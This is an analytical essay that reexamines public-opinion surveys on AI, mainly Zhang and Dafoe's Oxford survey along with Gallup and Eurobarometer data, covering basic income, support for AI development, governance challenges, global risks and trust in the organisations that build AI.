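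*Facing the Future* also tested preferences with conjoint analysis, a method in which people choose between pairs of imaginary options whose features vary. The options were retraining programmes that differed in provider, method of delivery and length. Respondents in all three countries preferred programmes provided by employers and a mix of online and classroom teaching. They liked short, one-off workshops best.

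### Regulation, research and basic income

In a 2017 survey commissioned by a university, 70% of Americans agreed with a statement calling for more federal regulation of companies that use AI, for the sake of consumers' "personal information, privacy and security". Agreement was 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. Few people oppose that purpose, so the answers reflect support for privacy as well as for regulation. Government support for AI research was much less popular. Only 36% wanted more federal funding for university research on AI, and 26% wanted tax breaks for companies that do such research. Support for both was lower in rural areas, at 23% and 16%.

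Americans were almost evenly divided on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every adult. In 2017, Gallup found that 48% supported and 52% opposed using it "to help Americans who lose their jobs because of advances in artificial intelligence". Support was 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. It was also higher among women (52%) than men (43%), and among people aged 18 to 35 (54%) than those over 65 (38%).

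It is less clear exactly what these people supported. The question concerned workers who lose their jobs to AI, and Gallup describes the programme as a payment to adults below a certain income, but neither group includes all adults. The 2019 survey described a payment to every adult. In its survey on automation, Pew Research Center asked people to imagine that machines had become able to do many human jobs. Six in ten favoured a guaranteed income that would meet the basic needs of all citizens in that case, and the imagined scenario may explain the higher support.

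Gallup then asked supporters whether they would pay higher taxes for the programme. Multiplying the share who said yes by the level of support gives the share of all adults who wanted a basic income and were willing to pay for it.

| Percentage | US 2017 | US 2019 | UK 2019 | Canada 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a basic income | 48 | 43 | 77 | 75 |
| Supporters willing to pay higher taxes | 46 | 75 | 53 | 49 |
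| All adults who support it and would pay | 22 | 32 | 41 | 37 |
| Supporters who would tax companies that benefit from AI | 80 | 75 | 66 | 67 |

Support for a basic income was 34 points higher in the UK than in the US in 2019, but the gap was only nine points among people prepared to pay for it. In the US in 2017, people without a degree were more likely than graduates to support a basic income (51% to 42%), but only 38% of those supporters were willing to pay more tax for it, compared with 64% of graduates who supported it. As a result, 27% of all graduates both supported the policy and were willing to pay for it, compared with 19% of people without a degree. Most supporters preferred to have companies pay.

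By 2019 the pattern by education had reversed. Basic income had the support of 38% of Americans with no more than a high school education and 54% of those with a bachelor's degree. Andrew Yang's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination, which promised a basic income, may have won over educated Democrats. But Gallup had also changed its definition of basic income and the way it ran the survey, so these figures can't show how much opinion changed.

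Gallup suggests that support for a basic income was lukewarm because most people did not fear for their own job. The 2017 results are only weak evidence for this, since 52% of those who knew someone who had lost a job to AI favoured a basic income, four points above the national figure. Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson (2023), in *They’re Coming for You!*, found a link between perceptions of automation and support for a basic income that varied considerably by party.

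In more recent polls, answers still depend on whether the question is about the respondent's own job or work in general. *New Poll on Workers’ Attitudes to AI Reinforces Old Divides* (Rosen, 2025) describes a Pew poll in which more than half of American workers were worried about how AI might be used in the workplace in the future. Gallup's figure was 23%, but Gallup asked workers about losing their own job, while Pew's question could cover anything from surveillance to other people's redundancies. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed recent polls and found that workers who worry about losing their own job are still a minority.

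## Support for developing AI and for managing it carefully

People can expect a great deal from AI without wanting it developed, so Zhang and Dafoe asked all 2,000 of their respondents, "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" They then asked whether AI, robots or both "require careful management". 41% supported development, and 82% agreed about careful management. The two questions measure different things, and most of the people who supported developing AI must also have wanted it carefully managed. The figures therefore don't necessarily show a public that is lukewarm about AI and anxious to have it controlled.

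### Support without much conviction

| Answer | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 13 |
| Somewhat support | 28 |
| Neither support nor oppose | 28 |
| Somewhat oppose | 13 |
| Strongly oppose | 9 |
| I don't know | 10 |

Supporters outnumbered opponents 41% to 22% but were not a majority of the sample. Only about a fifth of respondents chose "strongly support" or "strongly oppose". On a scale from −2 ("strongly oppose") to 2 ("strongly support"), the average among people who gave an opinion was 0.25, a quarter of the way from neutral to "somewhat support".

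Respondents had just read mild examples of AI, which may have raised even this figure. "Development" could also mean anything from university research to selling products, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting it.

### Who supported it

Support varied widely between groups. The table compares the raw gaps with what remains of them after Zhang and Dafoe's regression.

| Groups compared | Support (%) | Raw gap (points) | Gap in the regression (standard deviations) | Rough equivalent (points) |
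|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates and people with high school or less | 57 and 29 | 28 | 0.18 | 7 |
| Computing or programming experience and none | 58 and 31 | 27 | 0.30 | 12 |
| Household income over $100,000 and under $30,000 | 59 and 33 | 26 | 0.16 | 6 |
| Men and women | 47 and 35 | 12 | 0.17 | 7 |

Graduates tend to earn more than other people and are more likely to have studied computing, so the same people contribute to three of the four raw gaps. The regression separates these traits by estimating, for example, how much support differs between men and women who are alike in age, race, education, employment, income, party, religion and computing background.

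The last column is a rough conversion that assumes opinions follow a bell curve, with 41% of people above the threshold for support. Shifting the curve up by 0.18 standard deviations puts about another 7% of people above that threshold.

Zhang and Dafoe write that other characteristics do not easily explain these differences. All four differences remain in the regression, but three shrink by more than half, and the education gap falls from 28 points to about seven. Most of the gap between college graduates (57%) and people who left education after high school (29%) therefore reflects other differences between the two groups rather than the effect of going to college.

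Computing experience has the largest effect, but the category is broad. It contains 735 people, only 222 of whom said they had programming experience. Zhang and Dafoe seem to have included everyone who ticked any of the computing boxes, most often the one for having taken at least one college course in computer science (501 people). People who choose such a course probably liked technology already. A degree in computer science or engineering added almost nothing further (0.05, with a standard error of 0.09), since everyone with one already counted as experienced.

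Several other traits mattered in the regression. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans (by 0.20 standard deviations), and people with no religion were more supportive than Christians (0.16). Respondents under 38 were more supportive than those between 38 and 72, but among older people support did not keep falling with age. The estimate for people aged 73 or over was about the same as for the middle groups, though with only 176 people it was too uncertain to count as significant. Race and employment made no clear difference, and neither did attending college without getting a four-year degree. (Zhang and Dafoe's table marks the income effect as significant at the 1% level, which looks like a slip. An estimate of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.08 only just reaches the usual 5% level.)

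Zhang and Dafoe suggest that women, poorer people and people with less education are less keen on AI because they have more to lose from automation, and they cite an OECD analysis that found these groups' jobs to be at higher risk. Gallup's results support this only in part. Workers without a degree were 13 points more likely than graduates to worry about losing their job to technology. Even if every worried worker had withheld support from AI for that reason, that difference would explain less than half of the raw 28-point gap in support.

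For women, a broader wariness of technology may matter more than concern about losing jobs to automation. Zhang and Dafoe mention earlier Pew research in which American women were more likely than men to consider genetically modified food unsafe and to oppose nuclear power plants and fracking, none of which is likely to automate jobs. Women were also less positive about AI than men in the European Union, where 54% of women and 67% of men viewed it positively in 2017.

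### From 41% to 77%

In the survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, 77% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect. This seems far more enthusiastic than the Oxford survey's result, but the difference may come from how the questions were asked. Almost no one in the Gallup survey was neutral, while 37% of respondents in the Oxford survey took no side. Gallup's results look like those of a forced-choice question, which offers neither a neutral option nor "don't know".

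In the Oxford survey, after weighting, 40.9% of respondents supported developing AI and 21.7% opposed it. Another 27.8% were neutral, and 9.5% did not know.

1. Leave out the 373 people who took no side. Of the 626 who remain, 409 were supporters, which is 65%. This step alone covers 24 of the 36 points between 41% and 77%.
2. Leaving people out amounts to assuming that, if pressed, they would have split the same way as everyone else. They might not have. If all 373 had come down against AI, support would have stayed at 41%, and if all had come down in favour, it would have reached 78%.
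3. That range only just includes Gallup's 77%, and nearly everyone in the middle would have had to lean towards AI to produce it. So the format probably explains most of the gap but not all of it.

The remaining 12 points or so may come from Gallup's question and who was asked it. Gallup asked about AI's effect on work and life, and someone may expect a technology to have a good effect without wanting to promote it. The 77% also excludes everyone who did not expect fundamental change.

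A 2017 Morning Consult poll supports the 65% figure. Zhang and Dafoe report that it found 51% of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it, which means 62% of those who took a side were in favour.

Forcing survey respondents to choose a side can help a pollster predict a vote, because some people who lean one way would pick a neutral option rather than work out which way they lean. But the result does not measure enthusiasm. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports on a more recent survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, 42% a negative one, and 32% an equal mixture of both. If only the positive and negative answers were counted, 71% would be negative.

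Dreksler and colleagues looked at a database of survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 11% offered "I don't know" as an answer. The Oxford survey was unusually careful in offering it, which partly explains why its numbers are less striking.

### A statement borrowed from Europe

Zhang and Dafoe took the statement about careful management from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey of public opinion, to compare Americans with Europeans. Earlier versions covered robots but not AI. According to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*, 91% of Europeans agreed in 2012 that robots require careful management, and 89% did in the following survey.

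In the EU as a whole, 88% agreed with the 2017 version of the statement, "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management". The polling company TNS opinion did the fieldwork between 18 and 27 March 2017 (European Commission, *Eurobarometer 87.1*, 2017). Interviewers questioned people face to face in all 28 member states, according to Innovators Magazine.

For the Oxford survey, Zhang and Dafoe kept the Eurobarometer's answer options but randomly assigned each respondent one of three question wordings. The table combines "totally agree" with "tend to agree", and does the same for disagreement.

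| The technology in the statement | People | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | 656 | 82 | 5 | 13 |
| AI | 667 | 84 | 4 | 11 |
| Robots | 677 | 82 | 8 | 10 |

The average answers did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.146). With about 670 people in each group, a difference in agreement of less than four or five percentage points would be hard to tell from chance, so the experiment rules out a large effect of wording but not a small one. People disagreed slightly more often when asked about robots than about AI, but this was the largest contrast between the groups, and a contrast picked for its size after seeing the results may well be due to chance.

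The reason the wording made so little difference is less clear. In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people's ideas of "AI" and "robots" overlap. But they attribute the result to the wrong experiment, the one in which respondents picked out products that use AI or robotics. The choice of term made a large difference in that experiment, so respondents could tell the two apart when they had a reason to.

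Respondents may have thought that both technologies need care, or they may have been responding mainly to the words "require careful management" and would have agreed about almost any machine. Asking a fourth group about an ordinary machine, such as a dishwasher, would have helped to settle this.

### Americans and Europeans

At 82%, the United States ranked ahead of only Hungary (80%) and Romania (75%) among 29 countries. The full set of answers does not support the conclusion that Americans cared less about managing AI than Europeans did.

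| | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Don't know (%) | Agree, among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 82 | 6 | 12 | 93 |
| European Union, 2017 | 88 | 7 | 5 | 93 |

Americans were no more likely than Europeans to disagree, but they were more than twice as likely to answer "don't know", and more likely to do so than people in any EU country. Among people with an opinion, about 93% agreed in both the United States (82/88) and the EU (88/95). By this measure the United States rises from 27th place to about 20th. Zhang and Dafoe mention "don't know" answers as part of the reason for the low American rank, and these answers account for the entire gap between the United States and the EU average.

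Many of the "I don't know" answers probably resulted from how the surveys were run. A YouGov questionnaire lists "I don't know" with the other answers, while in a face-to-face interview people have to admit it to a stranger, and interviewers often do not read it out as an option. The 15 months between the two surveys may also have mattered, but these answers do not necessarily mean that Americans were more uncertain.

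### How much agreement is worth

The careful-management item is prone to acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. Agreeing with any version means endorsing careful management, so a person who clicks "tend to agree" out of politeness or boredom adds to the 82%. Zhang and Dafoe could have given half the sample an opposite statement, such as that AI can safely be left to develop by itself, and checked whether about as many people disagreed with it as agreed with the original.

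The Oxford survey contains a rough check on acquiescence. Respondents also considered the statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate, and an average of only 23% agreed across the four time frames. Anyone who agrees with every statement must be among that 23%. Subtracting all of them from the 82% still leaves 59%, about ten times the 6% who disagreed. This isn't a strict limit, because acquiescence also affects people who agree only when they have no view of their own, and they may have had firmer views about jobs. But acquiescence would have to be extremely widespread to reverse the result.

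The European answers also suggest that acquiescence does not explain most of the agreement. Disagreement was highest in Romania, at 17%. Agreement was highest in the Netherlands, at 96%, and Swedes were the most likely to "totally agree" (75%). Researchers tend to find more acquiescence in southern Europe than in the north, so it would probably not put the Dutch and the Swedes near the top.

A survey in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, used the AI version of the statement again. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report in *Preliminary Survey Results* (2023) that 91% of 4,000 Americans agreed, as did 92% of respondents in ten European countries. They concede in a footnote that this kind of question "invites consent", but argue that changes over time are still informative because the wording stayed the same.

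That argument is fair, but it fits some of the results better than others. The reported rise in American agreement since 2018 is eight points, but "don't know" answers fell by six points over the same period, so most of the rise could simply reflect more people having an opinion. The increase in strong agreement is more convincing. The share of Americans who "totally agree" rose from 52% to 71%, or from about 59% to 76% if "don't know" answers are excluded. That increase is too large to be explained by the drop in undecided people.

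The item's main weakness is that it doesn't specify who would manage AI, what rules they would apply or what anyone would have to give up. The head of an AI company who wants no new laws and a campaigner who wants to close that company down could both "totally agree". It is much easier to agree that AI should be managed carefully than to say who should manage it. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 poll in which half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed.

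### Regulation, a slowdown or a ban

Respondents could agree that AI should be carefully managed without supporting enforceable government rules, slower development, or a ban on some or all of the work. Careful management can also mean that a company tests its AI software before release, or that a doctor checks every automated diagnosis at a hospital.

In the Oxford survey, at least 23% of respondents both supported developing AI and wanted it carefully managed. Support for developing AI was 41%, while only 6% of respondents disagreed that it should be carefully managed and at most 12% did not know. Even if everyone in those two groups supported developing AI, the other supporters would still be 23% of the sample, and those who disagreed would be only 15% of supporters (6/41). In the 2017 Eurobarometer, 68% of Europeans called robots and AI a good thing for society and 88% wanted them carefully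 managed, so at least 56% held both views.

The pattern held in a later Eurobarometer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), more than six in ten Europeans considered robots and AI good for society, and 84% wanted careful management. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the latter result as being about privacy and transparency in the workplace. (That narrower setting may be why agreement was lower than the 92% in the 2023 survey. With an item this general, differences of a few points are hard to interpret.)

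Answers change a good deal when a question becomes more concrete. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2021 study by O'Shaughnessy and others that asked the same Americans about both careful management and government regulation. More people supported regulation than opposed it, but far fewer supported it than supported careful management. Support for regulating particular uses of AI was generally just under 50%, with many people undecided. The exception was autonomous weapons, which a majority wanted regulated.

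The contrast is sharper in two American polls from January 2023. In one, 91% agreed that AI requires careful management. In the other, by Monmouth University, only 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and 41% opposed it. Almost nobody objects to careful management, but a new agency has a budget and the power to refuse permission, and many Americans dislike such agencies whatever they regulate.

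However, stricter measures do not always get much less support. In an August 2023 poll that Dreksler and colleagues also cite, 64% of American adults thought the government should regulate AI, and 57% thought development should stop until a global ethical framework is in place. Stopping development is far more drastic than regulating it, but support was only seven points lower. The mention of an ethical framework probably made stopping sound reasonable, and there was nothing in the question about the downsides.

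More recent polls have measured support for specific rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That is higher than the Oxford figure for careful management, so making a demand more specific does not necessarily lower support. But most people would want an off switch on any powerful machine, and voters cannot easily see what they would lose by having one. In the same survey, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. This result is more informative because people who chose standards had to reject a real alternative.

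The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025, and presented them with the argument that regulating AI may harm innovation. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to this argument. Majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress, along with an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

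These respondents supported regulation even after considering a reason to oppose it, so their answers are better evidence of support than the Oxford survey's 82%. But those answers can't show what Americans would have said in 2018, when few people had used a chatbot and Congress was not yet considering these proposals.

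## Which AI problems people judged likely and important

In the Oxford survey, 82% of respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management, but they had not yet been asked what needed managing. Later in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe described 13 specific problems, called governance challenges, and asked how likely and how important each one was. Each respondent rated five of them, so between 738 and 807 people rated each challenge.

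After each description came three questions:

1. How likely was the challenge to "impact large numbers of people in the U.S." in the next ten years?
2. How likely was it to do so around the world?
3. How important was it, over the same ten years, that tech companies and governments carefully manage it?

For the first two questions, people chose one of seven bands, from less than 5% to more than 95%. Zhang and Dafoe counted each answer as the middle of its band (70% for "60–80%", for example). For the third, people used a scale from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). The last column of the table shows the US likelihood multiplied by the importance.

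| Challenge | What respondents read about | US (%) | World (%) | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | AI that sifts messages, photos and camera footage at the expense of privacy and civil liberties | 69 | 71 | 2.56 | 1.77 |
| Data privacy | Careless handling of the personal data used to train AI | 67 | 69 | 2.62 | 1.75 |
| Digital manipulation | AI that spreads fake or harmful content online | 69 | 71 | 2.53 | 1.74 |
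| Cyber attacks | AI that helps to steal data or shut down power grids and hospital networks | 66 | 69 | 2.59 | 1.71 |
| Autonomous vehicles | The safety of self-driving cars and trucks | 62 | 61 | 2.56 | 1.58 |
| Technological unemployment | A good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation | 62 | 65 | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| Value alignment | AI that unintentionally acts against its users' values, for instance by physically harming people | 60 | 64 | 2.55 | 1.54 |
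| Disease diagnosis | Wrong or unexplained diagnoses by medical AI | 60 | 63 | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| US–China arms race | Two countries rushing to deploy military AI that they can't fully control | 60 | 63 | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| Hiring bias | Unfair or opaque AI in hiring | 60 | 62 | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on military robots that attack without human control | 55 | 62 | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| Criminal justice bias | Unfair or opaque AI in sentencing and parole | 56 | 58 | 2.53 | 1.41 |
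| Critical AI systems failure | Failures in the military or infrastructure that could kill a tenth of humanity or more | 55 | 58 | 2.47 | 1.36 |

### What the ranking measures

Multiplying each challenge's US likelihood by its importance ranks surveillance first (0.69 × 2.56 = 1.77) and critical AI systems failure last (0.55 × 2.47 = 1.36). Likelihood largely determines the ranking, although Zhang and Dafoe describe the score as giving equal weight to likelihood and importance. The highest US likelihood is 26% above the lowest, while the highest importance is only 6% above the lowest. Sorting the 13 challenges by US likelihood alone moves none of them by more than two places.

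The two measures have equal influence if each challenge's score on each measure is converted to standard deviations above or below the average and the two results are added. Data privacy then comes first, but the top four are the same challenges and systems failure is still last. Unemployment drops from sixth place to near the bottom. The makeup of the top four is therefore fairly solid, but the order in the middle depends on how the measures are combined.

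The importance ratings alone say little about priorities. With some 670 opinions on each challenge, two averages have to differ by about 0.08 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only 14 of the 78 possible pairs differ by that much, and all 14 involve data privacy, unemployment or systems failure. In the chart in Zhang and Dafoe's conference paper, the importance axis runs from 2.45 to 2.65, which makes the challenges look much further apart than they are on a scale from 0 to 3. (Between 11% and 15% of people had no opinion on a challenge's importance, and the replacement rule for "don't know" answers narrows the range slightly. Without those answers it is 2.46 to 2.63.)

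For each of the 13 challenges, more than half of respondents chose "very important." They rated the challenges one at a time, so, as with the statement about careful management, they didn't have to weigh one priority against another. Asking people to choose, say, three challenges for the government to tackle first would have better shown which ones mattered most to them.

The descriptions also differ in ways that may have affected the ratings. Respondents who read about hiring learned that AI might be less biased than people, and those who read about autonomous weapons learned that robots could reduce the use of human soldiers, while the text on surveillance covered only dangers. Two of the challenges are really policies. Someone who feared automation but disliked welfare could have marked down the guarantee of a good standard of living, which came second to last in importance. (There is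 also a slip in the text on criminal justice, which credits AI with the potential for less biased "hiring decisions". It looks like a leftover from the item on hiring.)

Zhang and Dafoe point out that all four leading challenges had been in the news. In a January 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, Zhang said she had expected people to worry about data privacy and digital manipulation after the stories about hacking and Facebook. She also said people in the pilot surveys had picked the same four challenges. News coverage probably explains part of the result, but the survey did not measure what respondents had read or watched.

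### At home and abroad

Respondents thought almost every challenge was more likely to affect large numbers of people around the world than in the United States. Most of the differences were between two and four percentage points. The difference for autonomous weapons was larger, at 7.6 points, according to Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix C*, and these weapons move from eleventh place to seventh if the score uses the worldwide likelihood. Respondents may have pictured them on foreign battlefields, but the survey didn't ask where they expected the weapons to be used.

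Careful answers should produce slightly higher figures for the world than for the United States, since anything that affects large numbers of Americans also affects large numbers of people worldwide. Only the safety of autonomous vehicles had a lower worldwide figure, by 0.7 points, which is well within chance. Data privacy was 1.7 points higher worldwide, but this difference did not pass Zhang and Dafoe's stricter threshold for 13 tests (*p* below 0.004).

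### Older people and computing graduates

Responses varied much more between groups of people than between challenges. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) report that 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. They suggest this difference might explain why older people were less keen on developing AI.

The age groups in between fit that explanation less well. People aged 38 to 53 were clearly less supportive of AI than younger people, but their importance rating was only 0.11 higher, with a standard error of 0.07. The rating was 0.35 higher among people aged 54 to 72 and 0.44 higher among the oldest. Older people may also be more willing to call any problem very important. The survey's questions about other global dangers, such as food crises, could help check this, because an age gap of the same size on those questions would have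 nothing to do with AI.

People with a degree in computer science or engineering gave ratings 0.35 points lower in the same regression. Zhang and Dafoe allowed the effect of each trait to differ between challenges, so the estimates they printed, including those for age, apply strictly to hiring bias, the baseline challenge. They omitted the other estimates for lack of space. Their chart of the subgroups shows lower ratings from these graduates for every challenge, but only about 75 of them rated any one challenge.

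Zhang and Dafoe also suggest that this lower concern could explain why computing graduates support AI more, but their own regressions don't fit that explanation. Support for AI was associated with computing or programming experience rather than with a degree. Lower concern about the challenges was clearly associated with the degree, while experience had no effect (−0.01). If low concern produced support, the same trait should predict both. When her interviewer asked about the contrast, Zhang said she had no very good explanation.

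College graduates in general were more supportive of developing AI than less educated people, but they also rated the baseline challenge as slightly more important (by 0.15).

In a later talk, Zhang suggested that concern might follow a U-shaped curve as expertise rises. People with little expertise are somewhat worried, those with computing degrees are less worried, and many machine learning researchers are worried. The Oxford survey can't test whether concern rises again among researchers, because a sample of 2,000 ordinary adults would include hardly any of them.

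### AI among 15 global risks

Zhang and Dafoe began the survey by asking each respondent about five of 15 global risks, before defining AI or describing any of its problems. They took the list from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2018* and simplified the wording. They defined a global risk as an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was to happen within ten years, using the same seven bands, and rated the negative impact it would have, from 0 ("minimal") to 4 ("catastrophic").

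| Risk | Likelihood (%) | Impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69 | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68 | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65 | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60 | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60 | 2.62 |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 57 | 2.65 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56 | 2.25 |
| Global recession | 56 | 2.61 |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 55 | 2.46 |
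| Water crises | 54 | 2.90 |
| Food crises | 52 | 2.76 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50 | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49 | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45 | 2.29 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45 | 2.33 |

Respondents rated harm from AI as the least likely risk, tied with synthetic biology, which includes genetic engineering. They gave only the failure to address climate change a lower impact rating.

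The average rating for AI's impact was low, but respondents disagreed a good deal. About 15% thought the impact would be catastrophic, the same share as for a conflict between major countries. However, 22% called it minimal or minor, compared with 6% for such a conflict, and another 15% did not know.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the average American may not see AI as a serious global risk, or that people may worry about advanced AI in the long run without expecting disaster within ten years. Answers to a later survey question support the second interpretation, because respondents were fairly pessimistic about the long-run effect of machines that outperform humans.

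They also describe a gap between the public and experts, and conclude that the public needs educating about the danger. The evidence for this gap is mixed. One of the two expert sources they cite is a World Economic Forum survey of nearly 1,000 experts, but they acknowledge in a footnote that those experts also rated "adverse consequences of technological advances" low in likelihood and impact compared with other risks. That category combined AI with geo-engineering and synthetic biology, so the comparison is only rough. The two groups also agreed on most other risks. Both rated extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks as the most likely, and weapons of mass destruction as having the greatest impact.

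### Why the percentages are not forecasts

The 15 likelihoods add up to 841%. Taken literally, this means the public expected about eight disasters in ten years, each harming at least a tenth of humanity. The expected number of disasters is the sum of their probabilities even if one makes another more likely, so this calculation doesn't assume the risks are independent, although Zhang and Dafoe say it does.

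Zhang and Dafoe consider three explanations. People may believe the world is in a worse state than it is. They may have taken "significant negative impact" to mean something fairly mild, though this fits poorly with average impact ratings between "moderate" and "severe". Or they may have tended to pick the middle band of the answer scale, 40% to 60%.

The answers strongly support the third explanation. The middle band was the most common answer for eight of the 15 risks, including harm from AI. The averages for all 15 risks lie between 45% and 69%, as do all 13 averages for the governance challenges in the United States. The midpoints of the seven bands average exactly 50%, so people answering at random would have predicted about 7.5 disasters, close to the survey's 8.4.

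Comparisons between items are still informative, because random clicking would not have put natural disasters 24 points above AI, and a pull towards the middle affects every item. The absolute figures tell us very little. Zhang and Dafoe warn against reading them literally, but a paragraph later they do so themselves, combining the 45% for harm from AI with the survey's 54% forecast of machines that outperform people by 2028 to infer a risk of 80% if such machines arrive. Both numbers come from the same kind of scale, and neither is reliable enough for that calculation.

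### The failure that could kill a tenth of humanity

People rated value alignment as more important (2.55) than critical AI systems failure (2.47), even though such a failure could kill over 700 million people and the only concrete harm in the description of value alignment was that AI might physically hurt people. This puzzled Zhang and Dafoe enough for them to discuss it separately. Zhang said in her interview that value alignment's high rating had surprised her because the idea is so abstract.

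Zhang and Dafoe believe that respondents rated the catastrophe as less important because they thought it unlikely. If so, the importance ratings already include a judgement about probability, and a low rating does not mean that people would be unconcerned if the catastrophe happened.

Perceived likelihood does not explain well how respondents rated the importance of systems failure. They put its likelihood in the United States only about five points below that of value alignment (55% against 60%), a gap too small to offset hundreds of millions of deaths. They also rated autonomous weapons the least likely of all 13 challenges in the US but the third most important. Across the 13, the correlation between US likelihood and importance is about 0.42, which is weak for so few items, and it falls to 0.26 when systems failure is excluded.

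Zhang and Dafoe extend the same interpretation to the impact ratings for global risks, where it fits even less well. Respondents were told to suppose that the event had happened when they rated its impact. They also rated weapons of mass destruction as one of the less likely risks but gave them the highest impact, so they could clearly tell likelihood from impact.

Disbelief seems a better explanation. The deaths appear only in the last sentence of the description, as something that "some worry" about. Anyone who found this far-fetched could ignore it and rate the rest, which is about failures in power grids, highways and hospital networks. The likelihood answers suggest that many people did so. They gave systems failure a 58% chance of affecting large numbers of people worldwide, but at the start of the survey people had given only 45% to AI causing widespread harm of any kind. An accident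 that killed a tenth of humanity would count as widespread harm from AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. (Some of the difference may have another cause, as people often find a danger more likely once someone has spelled out how it could happen.)

The headings may also have affected how respondents judged the problems. Value alignment appeared under the heading "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", a goal few people seem likely to call unimportant. The heading "Prevent critical AI systems failures" sounds more like a technical task for engineers.

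The gap of 0.08 is also weak evidence of a real difference. It is about the smallest that a comparison of this size can detect, and Zhang and Dafoe singled out this pair after seeing the results. The public may well have considered the two challenges equally important. That would still be odd, but the scale stopped at "very important", which 56% had already chosen for value alignment. Respondents who thought a global catastrophe far worse than a robot injuring its owner could not express a difference that large.

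## Confidence in those who build and manage AI

Respondents thought it important for tech companies and governments to manage AI's problems carefully, but fewer than half had much confidence in either to do it well. Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, separately, how much they had in them to manage the development and use of AI in the public's best interests. For each question, respondents rated five randomly chosen organisations on a four-point scale from "no confidence" to "a great deal of confidence".

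In the table, "confident" means a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, and "not confident" means not too much or none. Nearly everyone else answered "I don't know". A dash means the organisation was not listed for that question.

| Organisation | Develop: confident (%) | Develop: not confident (%) | Manage: confident (%) | Manage: not confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | 35 | – | – |
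| US military | 49 | 38 | – | – |
| Tech companies | 44 | 43 | 42 | 45 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 45 | 38 | 47 |
| International research organisation (such as CERN) | 41 | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Amazon | 40 | 48 | 35 | 50 |
| Non-profit AI research organisation (such as OpenAI) | 40 | 37 | – | – |
| Google | 39 | 47 | 33 | 53 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 38 | 49 | – | – |
| Apple | 37 | 49 | 33 | 53 |
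| FBI | 35 | 52 | – | – |
| CIA | 35 | 52 | – | – |
| NATO | 30 | 49 | – | – |
| US civilian government | 30 | 57 | – | – |
| Facebook | 19 | 68 | 21 | 65 |
| Partnership on AI | – | – | 39 | 42 |
| Non-government scientific organisation (such as AAAI) | – | – | 38 | 40 |
| United Nations | – | – | 29 | 58 |
| International organisations (such as the UN and EU) | – | – | 28 | 56 |
| US federal government | – | – | 27 | 60 |
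| US state governments | – | – | 27 | 61 |

(On managing AI, Zhang and Dafoe's text gives 41% for tech companies and 26% for the federal government, but the answers in their topline tables add up to 41.8% and 27.1%. Dropping the decimals before adding would produce both of the lower figures.)

The words "in the best interests of the public" refer mainly to an organisation's motives. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge this in their 2020 paper and suggest that later studies also measure competence, transparency and honesty. A low rating is ambiguous. "Not too much confidence" could be the answer of someone who thinks the UN means well but gets nothing done, or of someone who thinks the NSA is very good at AI and will use it to read people's emails.

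### Universities and the military

Zhang and Dafoe's summary puts university researchers and the US military at the top of a single ranking of trust to "develop and manage" AI. They merged the two questions because the results were similar. But neither universities nor the military were on the second list, so "most trusted" holds only for building AI. (Zhang and Dafoe explain that the lists differ because it seemed inappropriate to ask one or the other question about some organisations.)

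Of the seven organisations on both lists, six scored three to six points lower for managing AI than for developing it. Facebook was the exception. A similar drop would leave universities and the military at about 45% for managing AI, still ahead of everyone else. This is only a guess, because people who are happy for the military to build its own AI may not want generals overseeing how hospitals and banks use theirs.

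University researchers lead only narrowly, even on building AI. Zhang and Dafoe write that they are the only group in which a majority had confidence, but the figure is 50.2%, with a margin of error of more than four points. Tech companies were about six points behind, roughly the largest gap that chance could easily produce between two samples of this size.

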